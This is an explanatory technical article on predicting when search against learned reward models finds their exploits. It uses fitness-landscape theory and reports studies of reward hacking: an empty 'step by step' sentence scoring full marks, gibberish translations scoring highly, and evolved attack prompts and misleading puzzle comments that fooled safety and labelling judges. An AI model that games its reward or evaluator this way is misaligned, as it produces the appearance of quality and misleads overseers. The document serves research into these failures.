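# Predicting when search against a learned reward model will find its exploits

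## Reward models, search and fitness landscapes

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a response, usually text that a language model has written in answer to a prompt. Developers train it to score responses as people would, then use it where asking people would be too slow or too expensive. In search at inference time, which happens after training, a program draws many candidate responses to a prompt, or repeatedly revises a few, and returns the one with the highest score. This often improves answers, but it sometimes returns a bad response that the reward model has mistakenly scored very highly.

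Anyone deploying a search against a learned reward model would like to know beforehand how likely it is to find the model's exploits. Fitness-landscape theory studies a closely related problem, how the shape of a scoring function determines what a step-by-step search can reach. The theory began in biology nearly a century ago and later spread to the study of optimization algorithms, but researchers have barely started applying it to reward models.

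### What the score measures

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, the probability that a person prefers response a to response b is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))), where r is the score. Equal scores give 50%, and a 2-point lead for a gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

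The fit uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it, and a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. The comparisons also cover a tiny share of the responses that a language model could write. For all other responses, the network extrapolates from features that happened to accompany people's choices. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned during training to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The score is therefore a proxy that tracks quality where the training data constrained it but may diverge from quality elsewhere.

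Let u be a response's true quality, which the reward model's score r is meant to measure, and let e = r − u be the reward error. The subtraction makes sense only if r and u are on a common scale, which has to be set by convention. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifts each reward model's scores so that responses from the unoptimized language model average zero. Error does harm only when it varies between responses. If it is constant, so that r = u + c, the reward model still ranks all responses correctly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out.

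An exploit is a response with a high reward and low true quality. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on competition mathematics problems, using the score of a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution, as the reward. Within the first 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The language model had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This reward model grades by detecting mistakes, and the sentence contains none. If true quality is correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward r is 1, the true quality u is 0 and e is 1. Reinforcement learning found this exploit by changing the language model's weights, and a search at inference time, which leaves the weights fixed, might not find it.

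Overoptimization means that true quality falls while the reward being optimized still rises. Exploits can occur without it. Wahi reports that in a production system, a revised prompt that adopted an AI judge's favoured vocabulary raised the judge's pass rate on one criterion from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. To measure overoptimization itself, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and optimized against the smaller models. The gold score first rose and then fell. This experimental result concerns a stand-in for u and does not reveal any errors in the gold model itself.

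### Three kinds of search

Best-of-n draws n independent responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The response it keeps tends to be one that the reward model overrated. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this weakness to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

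Evolutionary search keeps a population of responses. Each round, it picks high-scoring responses as parents, alters or combines them into new responses, and carries the best into the next round. In Nguyen and Tulabandhula's *MEMETRON* (2025), a language model combines the parents, following an instruction to fuse two responses into a better one.

Simulated annealing repeatedly proposes changes to a single response. It accepts every change that raises the score, and accepts a change that lowers the score by d points with probability exp(−d/T). The "temperature" T falls during the search, so the search can accept worse versions early on but rarely does later.

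Researchers usually measure how hard any of these methods optimizes by KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of responses has shifted from the original language model's. This works well within a single method. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to best-of-n results up to n = 1,000 and then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of preference data, and its law explains 97% to 99% of the variance. The law holds for best-of-n and for policy tilting, which reweights a language model's responses by their reward, but neither procedure edits a response. KL divergence does not work for comparing different methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n did, and they advise against such comparisons. Forecasting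 the results of an evolutionary or annealing search probably requires describing what the search does from one response to the next.

### Landscapes

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the idea of a fitness landscape in 1932. Each location in his landscape is a genotype, and its elevation is that genotype's fitness (Huang, Zhou and Li, 2025, *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA*). More generally, a fitness landscape consists of a set of candidates, the moves that link them, and a score for each candidate. With text, the candidates are responses, and a move might swap a word, rewrite a sentence or merge two responses. Changing the set of moves changes the landscape, even if the reward model stays the same.

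Suppose a prompt asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and the reward model scores responses too highly when they apologize. A response either names a time or is vague, and it either opens with an apology or does not. Each move changes one of these two features.

| Response | True quality u | Reward error e | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boil it for ten minutes. | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| I'm sorry for the confusion. Boil it for ten minutes. | 5 | 0 | 5 |
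| Cooking times vary. | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| I'm sorry for the confusion. Cooking times vary. | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The vague apology is the exploit. Six terms describe the terrain around it.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimum | A candidate that no single move improves | "Boil it for ten minutes." An apology costs 1 point of reward and vagueness costs 4. |
| Basin | The starting points from which a given search ends at a given optimum | A search that always takes the largest gain ends at the vague apology from every start except the plain correct answer. |
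| Neighbour correlation | The correlation between the scores of candidates one move apart, high on smooth landscapes and low on rugged ones | Swapping "boil" for "cook" should barely change the score. Deleting a "not" may change it a great deal. |
| Epistasis | The effect of one change depends on which other changes are present | The apology lowers the reward by 1 beside a definite time and raises it by 5 beside a vague answer. |
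| Neutrality | Moves that leave the score unchanged | Writing "10" for "ten", if the reward model scores both alike. |
| Deception | Local improvements lead away from the candidate one wants to reach | From "Cooking times vary.", the largest gain is to add the apology, which leads away from the correct answer. |

A basin depends on the search procedure as well as the landscape. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) includes the local search procedure in its definition of a basin. In the egg example, a search that takes the first improvement it finds, instead of the largest, may go from "Cooking times vary." to the correct answer. If a single move could rewrite the whole response, the plain correct answer would be one move away from the exploit and would no longer be a local optimum.

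Epistasis matters because a landscape cannot have several peaks without it. Huang and colleagues note that when every change has a fixed effect that adds to the others, the landscape is fairly smooth and has a single optimum. Theorists often study the intermediate cases with the NK model, a family of random landscapes with N sites, each of which interacts with K others (*On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, 2025).

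### One set of responses, three heights

Since r = u + e for every response, the same responses and moves define three landscapes, one for the reward (r), one for true quality (u) and one for the error (e). Starting from "Cooking times vary.", naming a time raises r by 4, because u rises by 5 and e falls by 1. Adding an apology raises r by 5, because u falls by 1 and e rises by 6. The search uses only r, so only the increases of 4 and 5 affect its decision.

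In the egg table, the quality landscape has one peak, the plain correct answer, and the error landscape has one peak, the vague apology, but their sum, r, has two. Counting the peaks in r therefore cannot by itself show whether they come from quality, error or the conflict between them. An auditor can compute r for as many responses as the budget allows, but measuring u requires human ratings or at least a held-out score, a measure of quality that the search does not optimize, so the error landscape, which the auditor most wants, is the hardest to chart.

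Three questions about risk are easy to run together.

Whether an exploit exists depends only on r and u over the candidates, not on the moves available to the search. For a large reward model and all possible text, an exploit very likely exists, though this is an inference that no theorem guarantees. Failed attacks are weak evidence against it. Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to search for sequences of 100 tokens (words or word fragments) that would raise the score of flawed mathematical solutions. The average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95 on Skywork-1.5B, a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, but fell from 0.66 to 0.44 on another, Qwen-7B. Yet Qwen-7B does have an exploit, since it gave full marks to the empty sentence about solving the problem step by step.

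Whether a search can reach an exploit depends on the starting responses, the moves, the rule for accepting them and the budget. Wahi similarly distinguishes the behaviour a method can represent from the behaviour a particular optimizer discovers. A pure hill climber that starts from "Boil it for ten minutes." never finds the vague apology, because both available moves lower the reward. Simulated annealing can reach it by accepting a loss of 1 point on the way. In this toy calculation, it accepts the losing step, when proposed, with probability 37% at temperature 1 and 0.7% at temperature 0.2.

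Whether the search returns the exploit instead of a good response depends on the score of the best good response it also finds. If a fuller answer, with advice on cooling the egg, scored 8, a search that reached both would return the fuller answer, and the exploit, which scored 7, would do no damage. Estimating the risk requires answering all three questions, and landscape statistics mostly help with the one about reachability.

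### How much direct evidence there is

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have computed landscape statistics for a preference reward model over text responses and then tested whether they predict later overoptimization. This claim is less certain for blog posts and unpublished work inside companies than for research papers. Applying landscape theory to reward models therefore requires inference, because the theorems concern abstract landscapes and the experiments did not measure the landscapes of their reward models.

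Tiwari and colleagues computed a "basin volume" for process reward models, meaning the size of the region around an attack where the score stays high, not the set of starting points from which a search reaches it. For Skywork-1.5B, the volume was 1.50 around optimized tokens and 0.69 around random ones. For Qwen-7B, the contrast was larger (1.57 against 0.42), even though the attack on that model had failed. The volumes therefore did not rank these two models by how well the attack worked, and the study did not test whether they predict anything else.

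Nguyen and Tulabandhula assume, but do not measure, that the reward landscape over responses is rugged, with many separate peaks and abrupt jumps in score from small changes in text. Tiwari and colleagues found that rephrasing a solution without changing its meaning moved the score by 0.02 or less on average, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05 for the two reward models they tested, so the landscape around ordinary solutions is close to flat for that kind of change. But after reinforcement learning against Skywork-1.5B, rephrasing the resulting solutions cut the average reward from 0.64 to 0.47. The near-flat measurement came from a larger Skywork model, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to doubt that statistics gathered at ordinary responses describe the landscape near an exploit.

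In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) fine-tuned an image generator against a model of human preferences and tracked the preference model's sharpness, meaning how far its score drops under the worst small change to an image. Greater sharpness was correlated with lower scores from two other preference models (−0.80 and −0.67). They took the measurements during fine-tuning, when many quantities change together, so the correlations don't show that sharpness measured before optimization would predict these lower scores.

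Other studies measure landscapes over text with a different kind of score. *SAGE* (2026) scores prompts by task accuracy and finds that accuracy stays correlated over distances more than three times as long on one task as on two others. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) reports rugged landscapes with many peaks for programs that language models write. Both suggest that landscape statistics can be computed for text and differ between tasks. Neither study uses a learned reward, so neither has a landscape of reward-model errors.

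*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) is the best existing example of successful prediction. It decides where to cap n in best-of-n by comparing the true quality of the top-scoring responses with the average for the prompt. Computed on one half of the data, this statistic reliably predicted where a cap helped on the other half, about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did. It ignores the moves that connect responses, so its value would be the same for a hill climber and an annealer working on the same pool of responses.

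## Writing down the search: moves, acceptance rule and budget

A reward model defines a search landscape only once the moves are specified. Mambwe (2026), in *Permutation-based Reasoning and Intelligence Search Method (PRISM)*, measured how much the choice of moves matters. Mambwe put six fixed instructions for solving a maths problem (restate, identify, plan, compute, check, answer) into all 720 possible orders and scored each order by a language model's accuracy on the same 32 questions. With the same 720 scores, the correlation between neighbours, which are orders one move apart, was 0.547 when a move took out one instruction and inserted it elsewhere, 0.411 when it swapped two instructions, and 0.297 when it reversed a run of them. On artificial problems with 16 items to order, searches with well-matched moves found the best order in roughly 400 to 1,200 generations, while searches with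 badly matched moves often ran for 10,000 without finding it.

Jones concluded in *One Operator, One Landscape* that a search with several kinds of move works on several landscapes, one for each kind. MEMETRON, which Nguyen and Tulabandhula built to optimize language-model responses, has two kinds of move, one that merges two responses and one that rewrites a single response. MEMETRON is a useful worked example partly because its published description contains a wrong formula that an auditor would need to catch.

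### Merging two responses: GENETRON

GENETRON is the evolutionary half of MEMETRON. It starts from N responses sampled from one or more language models, and each generation has four steps.

1. The program draws two responses at random and keeps the one with the higher reward as a parent. It repeats this "binary tournament" until it has enough parents.
2. A language model merges a random pair of parents, following a prompt that also tells it to resolve their contradictions.
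3. The language model answers that prompt n times, and the program keeps the answer with the highest reward. Nguyen and Tulabandhula call this mutation, though it adds no random edits beyond ordinary sampling. In effect it is a second round of selection by reward.
4. The next population consists of the N highest-scoring responses from the whole history of the search, a rule known as elitism.

Tournaments use only the order of the scores, so in a population of 16 the top response wins one tournament in eight whether it leads by a tenth of a point or by fifty. That is twice its share under random choice. This limits how fast a greatly overrated response can take over. Elitism makes such a response hard to remove, because it leaves the population only after N others have outscored it. GENETRON stops when its budget runs out or when the best reward has barely risen for a set number of generations.

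### Rewriting one response: ANNETRON

ANNETRON, the other half, is a form of simulated annealing. The program gives the language model the current response and prompts it to compete with that response by writing a more accurate and polished version. It again draws n rewrites and keeps the best, then computes Δr, the reward of the new response minus the reward of the current one. Simulated annealing at temperature T accepts a worse response with probability exp(Δr/T), which is known as the Metropolis rule.

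Nguyen and Tulabandhula print this probability as exp(−Δr/T), in both the equation and the pseudocode. If the current response scores 6, the rewrite scores 5 and T is 0.5, then Δr is −1 and the correct probability is exp(−2), about 14%. The printed formula gives exp(2), about 7.4, which is not a probability. That formula is correct for minimization, where a worse candidate has a positive difference. A program that used it for maximization would accept every rewrite, however bad, and lowering T would change nothing. The mistake might not be visible in the results, because ANNETRON returns the best response it has accepted at any point, so the reported reward could still rise.

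After each step, ANNETRON multiplies T by a constant α between 0 and 1 (geometric cooling). With a starting temperature of 1 and α = 0.8, the chance of accepting a 1-point loss falls to 2% by the seventh step. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving T, so a temperature tuned for one reward model may be far too high or low for another. Drawing several rewrites also makes losses rarer. If each of three rewrites independently has an 80% chance of scoring below the current response, all three score below it only 51% of the time. Forecasting how far annealing can reach therefore requires the number of rewrites, n, and the reward scale as well as T.

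With a fixed temperature and the right correction, the Metropolis rule provably converges to a known distribution. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, describe QAlign, which cuts the current response at a random position and has the language model rewrite everything after the cut. It accepts the new response with probability min(1, exp(Δr/β) × L/L′), where Δr is the change in reward, β is the fixed temperature, and L and L′ are the lengths of the old and new responses. The length ratio is needed because a longer response has more places to cut. A move from 100 tokens to 200 with no change in reward is therefore accepted half the time. In the long run, QAlign visits each response in proportion to the language model's probability of writing it, multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward. Extra steps bring it closer to that fixed distribution, whereas a larger n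 in best-of-n keeps pushing towards higher reward. In Faria and Smith's experiments, best-of-n's performance declined as compute grew, but QAlign's did not.

That guarantee does not extend to ANNETRON. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, use prompted rewriting and the correctly signed rule to make training problems harder for a language model. They point out that an exact sampler would also need the probability that the language model proposes the reverse change, which they leave out because nobody can compute it in practice. The omission is probably large when the prompt asks for improvements, since a model following it should seldom propose a return to the worse version. ANNETRON is best treated as a heuristic whose behaviour has to be measured.

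### The gain of 11.78 logits

Nguyen and Tulabandhula tested the combined system on 100 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, wrote and revised the responses. PairRM, a reward model that compares responses in pairs, scored them. Each search began with 16 responses and ran for three rounds, and ANNETRON refined every response that GENETRON produced. The average score rose by 11.78 logits, the units of PairRM's raw output, from generation 1 (the original responses) to generation 4. The rise was statistically significant on 93 of the 100 prompts. Most of it came in the first two rounds, and the last round added only 1.96 logits.

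The experiment shows that the search raised PairRM's score, but not whether the responses improved, because PairRM both guided the search and scored the results. If the gain had come entirely from reward error, the averages and significance test results would have been the same. Ruling that out would have required a held-out score.

The unit is also easy to misread. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 11.78 logits would mean a 99.999% chance of winning a comparison, but PairRM's scores need not work that way. The default in *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023), which introduced the method behind PairRM, is to score a response by adding up its margins against all the other responses in the pool. If MEMETRON's final ranking used this default, the 11.78 logits are a difference between two such totals. Adding or removing responses would change that difference, so a response would have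 no fixed height on a landscape. Nguyen and Tulabandhula avoided this problem during refinement by comparing every rewrite with the response from before refinement began. This keeps the landscape fixed within one run of ANNETRON, but each run has a different reference response and so a different landscape.

The experiment they describe also differs from the algorithm. At each refinement step, the program picks the best of three rewrites, and the cooling schedule applies to the language model's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. They mention no acceptance test, so the experiment may not have included a Metropolis step. If it didn't, the misprinted formula did not affect the results.

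### Counting what the search scored

The search started with 16 responses and scored at most 1,168 candidates over three rounds. In each round, GENETRON drew three versions of each of 16 merged responses, for 48 candidates. ANNETRON then took each of the 16 through up to seven steps with three rewrites per step, for up to 336 more. The maximum is therefore 16 + 3 × (48 + 336) = 1,168, but the actual count could be lower because refinement stopped early after three steps without improvement.

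Nguyen and Tulabandhula conclude that MEMETRON outperforms best-of-16 sampling by making better use of the same 16 responses. But MEMETRON scores up to 73 times as many candidates, so a fairer test would give best-of-n about 1,168 draws. MEMETRON's 11.78-logit lead is also over the average of the original 16 responses, which is easier to beat than the best of them.

A pairwise reward model can require many more reward calls than there are candidates. Jiang and colleagues' default method compares every pair in both orders, so ranking MEMETRON's final 64 responses would take 64 × 63 = 4,032 comparisons. Their other method carries the current winner forward from one comparison to the next and picks a single best response after 63 comparisons.

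### Fluent moves and random edits

A search could also change a response by replacing random tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 200-token response has about 20 million neighbours that differ in one token, and most of them are damaged text. Such a search uses much of its budget on strings unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and it can end at gibberish that scores well. When a language model merges or rewrites responses instead, the results are mostly fluent. This should almost rule out gibberish exploits, but it doesn't protect against fluent ones, such as a needless apology or an empty promise to solve the problem step by step. The next section describes a translation experiment in which the choice of moves changed how much damage the search did.

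Using a language model to make the moves also makes it harder to define a response's neighbours. One rewrite could in principle turn a response into almost any other text, so nearness depends on how probable the rewrite is. Jones allowed for this by attaching probabilities to moves. Whether a response counts as a local optimum then depends on the search budget. If 1% of rewrites would raise the reward, a search that draws three rewrites per step and gives up after three steps without improvement will miss them 91% of the time, so in practice the response is a local optimum for that search.

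These probabilities vary with the language model. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 language models in the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, with the same starting populations. Some models with similar first-attempt scores had very different scores after 30 generations. The strongest predictor in the final regression was how often a model's output improved on its parents. An increase of one standard deviation in that rate went with a final score 0.53 standard deviations higher, after controlling for first-attempt ability and the size of the edits. Replacing part of a model's output with output from a model that improved on its parents less often made results worse, sharply so on two of the three tasks tested. Prompts and sampling settings also contribute to this behaviour, so upgrading the language model or editing the rewriting prompt creates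 a new search even if the rest of the code stays the same. None of the eight tasks used a learned reward model. If one had, a language model that reliably raises the reward would presumably do so as readily by exploiting the reward model's errors as by improving quality.

### Mind Evolution: a score that can be checked

Evolutionary search over text can work very well with a trustworthy score. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes Mind Evolution, a method from Google DeepMind in which a language model lists the faults in earlier answers as a critic, then revises them as an author. Four populations of answers evolve side by side and exchange their best members, for a maximum of 800 candidates. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of planning trips with budgets and other constraints, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 95.6% of the problems with Mind Evolution. Best-of-n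 with the same maximum solved 55.6% and made more calls to the language model (472 per problem on average, against 174).

Mind Evolution scores each plan with a program that parses it and checks it against the constraints. A plan that passes meets the constraints the program checks, which leaves little reward error to exploit. Lee and colleagues leave noisy learned evaluators to future work, so their success rates are weak evidence about searches against reward models.

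Parts of Mind Evolution's design would also behave differently with a learned score. It chooses parents with a softmax, which in its simplest form makes a candidate's chance of being chosen proportional to exp(score). If an exploit scored 5 points higher than 15 responses with equal scores, that form would choose it 91% of the time, compared with 12.5% in GENETRON's tournaments. Mind Evolution's checking program also returns written feedback on what is wrong, while an ordinary reward model returns only a number. Adding this feedback to the prompts raised success on TravelPlanner from 76.1% to 91.1%.

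The program also determines when the search stops. A TravelPlanner run ends at the first valid plan. On a meeting-planning benchmark, where the existence of a better schedule cannot be checked during the search, every run continued to its limit. On that benchmark, Mind Evolution used 5.35 million input tokens per problem and solved 85.0% of the problems, while best-of-n used 3.99 million and solved 69.4%. A search against a reward model similarly has no clear stopping point, because no score certifies that a response is right. The search continues past good responses towards higher scores until the scores plateau or the budget runs out.

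### Comparing searches at equal cost

A fair comparison of search methods also depends on how compute is counted. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed 600 logged runs in which three evolutionary methods wrote programs for five tasks. An evolutionary candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because the prompt contained the current program and some of its predecessors, while an independent sample used about 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of candidates therefore gave evolution roughly six times the compute. At equal tokens, evolution's lead over independent sampling was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and 23% to 28% in the other three, all on one geometry problem. Counting calls to the language model did little to correct the imbalance, since later calls have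 longer prompts. The lead also varied with the language model, averaging 30% when they repeated three of the tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports that one evolutionary method's lead over independent sampling on a scheduling task came almost entirely from an exploit. The method's best program scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions, which the scoring program accepted. With such programs excluded, the ratio fell to 1.02. Only 2 of the method's 40 runs found the exploit. Ten runs picked at random from the 40 would have included at least one of those two 44% of the time, and a single run 5% of the time. How the budget was split between more runs and longer runs also affected the ranking of methods. On one task, the method that came last with one run came first with forty.

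These scorers were ordinary programs, but the same arithmetic applies to a reward model. Tokens are the better unit for judging whether a search is worth the compute. The number of scored candidates probably matters more for the risk of exploits, because each one is another chance for the search to select a candidate whose score is much too high.

### What to record

An auditor should fix five things before measuring a landscape. The table fills them in for MEMETRON's experiment.

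| Item | MEMETRON's experiment |
|---|---|
| Move set, with the language model, prompts and sampling settings | Merging two responses and rewriting one, by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at a base sampling temperature of 1.5, keeping the best of three each time |
| Starting population | 16 responses per prompt, sampled from the same language model |
| Acceptance rule, including the choice of parents | Binary tournaments for parents. For rewrites, the best of three against a fixed reference response, with no acceptance test described |
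| Number of reward calls | Up to 1,168 candidates scored, with no count of pairwise comparisons |
| Stopping rule | Three rounds, each with up to seven refinement steps per response, or fewer after three steps without improvement |

The acceptance rule and the number of comparisons would have to come from the code. The log should also keep every scored candidate and its parents. MEMETRON's history keeps 64 of as many as 1,168 responses per prompt. The discarded rewrites are needed to estimate the neighbour correlation because the retained responses were selected for high reward.

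## What evolutionary searches against learned scores have found

The clearest experiment on evolutionary search against a learned score comes from machine translation. Researchers in that field often use automatic metrics in place of human raters. Many newer metrics closely resemble reward models because they are neural networks trained on people's ratings of translations. In *Breeding Machine Translations*, Jon and Bojar (2023) ran a genetic algorithm against several metrics and checked the results with other metrics held out of the search.

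### A genetic algorithm over tokens

Jon and Bojar used 150 Czech sentences from a news test set. For each sentence, they generated 40 English candidates with a translation model and used 50 copies of each to make a population of 2,000. In each of 300 generations, the search chose parents through tournaments of three, swapped the tails of about one pair of parents in ten, and replaced on average no more than one token per candidate. Insertions and deletions were a tenth as common as replacements. The search scored about 600,000 candidates per sentence, roughly 500 times MEMETRON's maximum, although many must have been duplicates.

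The search edited the text without a language model, so only the score kept it fluent. The replacement words came from one of three lists: the words in the 40 original candidates, those words plus dictionary translations of the words in the Czech sentence, or a full English word list.

Two of the scores were versions of COMET, a widely used learned metric. The reference-based version compares a translation with the Czech source and a human translation. The reference-free version receives only the source and the translation, much as a reward model receives only a prompt and a response. The main held-out score was UniTE, a newer learned metric from a different team.

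With the full word list, the search raised the reference-free COMET score on 148 of the 150 sentences, and the UniTE score fell on 142 of those. Against reference-based COMET, the search raised the score on 128 sentences, and the UniTE score fell on 57 of those. These counts include every drop larger than 0.001, so they don't show how far UniTE scores fell.

Jon and Bojar found that reference-free COMET gave high scores to very unusual words and to irrelevant names and adjectives, and low scores to punctuation. In one case, the search turned a correct translation, "Model was killed by chef.", into "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier".

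On well-formed translations, the two versions of COMET agree with human ratings about equally well. A developer who compared them only on such translations would not have learned that the reference-free version was much easier to exploit. The comparison is not quite even, because the reference-based score used a human translation, which pulled the search towards a correct answer. A deployed reward model usually has no correct answer to compare with, so the reference-free result is probably the better guide to its behaviour.

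### The same score with different moves

Jon and Bojar also ran the search without human translations, as a deployed system would have to. Where a metric needed a reference, they used the 40 original candidates instead. The table gives average scores over the 150 sentences.

| Method | Reference-free COMET | UniTE (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| The translation model's own first choice | 0.24 | 0.30 |
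| Best of the 40 originals by reference-free COMET | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Genetic algorithm on reference-free COMET, dictionary words | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| Genetic algorithm on reference-free COMET, full word list | 0.55 | −0.33 |
| Genetic algorithm on a sum of three metrics | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Choosing the best of the 40 originals by reference-free COMET slightly raised the held-out score. Genetic searches that edited the originals to raise the same metric lowered the held-out score to 0.03 with dictionary words and −0.33 with the full word list. The two searches reached almost the same reward, so the reward alone would not have shown which one lowered the held-out score more. Each search result comes from a single run.

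A longer word list did not always do more damage. When the score was ChrF, which measures the overlap of character sequences with the references, UniTE fell to 0.02 with words from the original candidates but only to 0.12 with the full word list. With the full list, the search also created a smaller share of the final translations (45%, against 73%). This is probably because most words in a full English list do nothing for a given sentence's ChrF score, so the search spent much of its budget on useless changes. Reference-free COMET rewarded unusual words, so the full list offered many changes that raised that score. The number of moves available to a search is therefore a poor guide to the risk, which depends on which moves raise the score.

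Some scores left the search almost no room for improvement. BLEU measures how much a translation's words and phrases overlap with those in the references. With the 40 original translations as references, the best-scoring translation is the one most like all the others, and it is usually already among the originals. Only 4% to 9% of the final translations were new, and UniTE scores barely changed.

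The sum in the last row added reference-free COMET, reference-based COMET and BLEU without rescaling. Editing to maximise this sum raised UniTE to 0.39, compared with 0.37 for choosing the best of the 40 originals by the same sum. UniTE was higher than for that choice on 43% of sentences and lower on 35%. Two other held-out metrics slightly favoured the unedited choice, so the evidence that editing helped is mixed. The section on choosing a score covers whether combined scores are a good remedy in general.

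The experiment had no human raters, and Jon and Bojar acknowledge that the held-out metrics probably share some weaknesses with the optimized ones, because their designs and training data are similar. If UniTE overrates some of the same bad translations as COMET, the true damage was greater than measured. Jon and Bojar kept the sample small because the search was slow. With both versions of COMET in the score, 150 sentences took five days on one GPU.

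### Later work on translation metrics

Jon, Popel and Bojar (2023), in *CUNI at WMT23 General Translation Task*, repeated the search with newer versions of COMET. They ran it against an equal mix of the two 2020 versions, then against an equal mix of their 2022 successors, with the same settings and starting translations. BLEU, now a held-out score, fell from 30.1 to 25.1 with the 2020 versions and rose to 31.7 with the 2022 versions. On a second set of sentences, BLEU fell by 8.5 points with the older versions and by 1.3 with the newer ones. UniTE rose in all four cases, and by more with the newer versions. They tentatively suggest that the newer metrics handle invented content and out-of-place words better. Updating a learned score can therefore considerably change the risk of exploitation even when the search code stays the same.

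They also entered the system in a translation competition. The search had created 21.7% of the sentences in their English–Czech entry, which beat their two systems that didn't use the search on COMET, ChrF and BLEU. This is weak evidence of better translations because the search had optimized versions of all three metrics, and they report no human ratings.

Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the opposite error, small changes that a metric penalizes too heavily. They ran four automatic searches, one of them genetic, on about 19,000 German–English translations and had people rate a sample of the results. In one example, changing "pot" to "casserole" lowered the COMET score by 2.4 standard deviations and the human rating by 1.0. Across three metrics, three test years and four search methods, the metric's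 score fell significantly more than the human ratings did in 25 of 36 comparisons.

The choice of moves mattered here too. Genetic word substitution lowered COMET by more than one standard deviation for about 12% of translations, while deleting words did so for 50% to 53%. Overly harsh scores do not create exploits, because a search for high scores moves away from low-scoring candidates, but they may still keep it from reaching better responses.

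### Searches that fooled their evaluators

Rainbow Teaming (2024) used evolutionary search to find prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, so that developers could test its defences. Its search algorithm, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates into a grid of categories and keeps the highest-scoring one in each cell. MAP-Elites is a quality-diversity method, meaning it looks for many different good candidates instead of a single best one. A learned reward model scored each prompt by the probability that the response was unsafe.

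*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the project's researchers, on what went wrong. Some of the evolved prompts fooled the reward model as well as the model under test. The reward model began to label safe responses as unsafe, and the grid filled up with prompts that didn't work. Samvelyan attributes this to the prompts being unlike anything in either model's training data. The team replaced the reward model with a judge that compares responses, which proved harder to fool. The account is first-hand but includes no numbers, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

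An overrated candidate can directly replace only the one in its own cell of the grid. But the search also uses that candidate as a parent, and its offspring can take over other cells. The grid may have filled up this way, though the account does not include the ancestry of the prompts.

Dharna and colleagues also describe a case where the learned error was in the sorting rather than the score. ACES, which generates varied programming puzzles, also uses a MAP-Elites grid. A language model assigns each puzzle to a cell by labelling the skills needed to solve it. In a test that started from only three puzzles, the language model writing the puzzles began adding comments that listed skills the code did not require. The labelling model copied these lists, and most of the cells filled with mislabelled puzzles. The developers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labelling model. An auditor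 of a quality-diversity search should therefore check any learned measure of diversity as carefully as the reward model.

In an older case from the same collection, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES to train a controller for the video game Doom inside a neural network that had learned to simulate the game. The controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters' fireballs from forming, which does not work in the real game.

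### Preference reward models

Few published experiments evolve responses against a preference reward model. MEMETRON is the closest match, but its experiment had no held-out score. Most of the other evidence comes from attackers that learn by changing a language model's weights.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes one such attacker, a language model trained to write responses that a reward model scores highly and other judges consider bad. It succeeded against three leading reward models and found a different weakness in each. One gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, and another to responses without punctuation. TextFooler, an existing attack that swaps words for close substitutes, had a low success rate even with 50 attempts per prompt. This is only mildly reassuring, because a search that merges or rewrites whole responses can change a response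 much more in one step. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning increased the share of gibberish responses that outscored a strong model's answers from about 1% to 100%.

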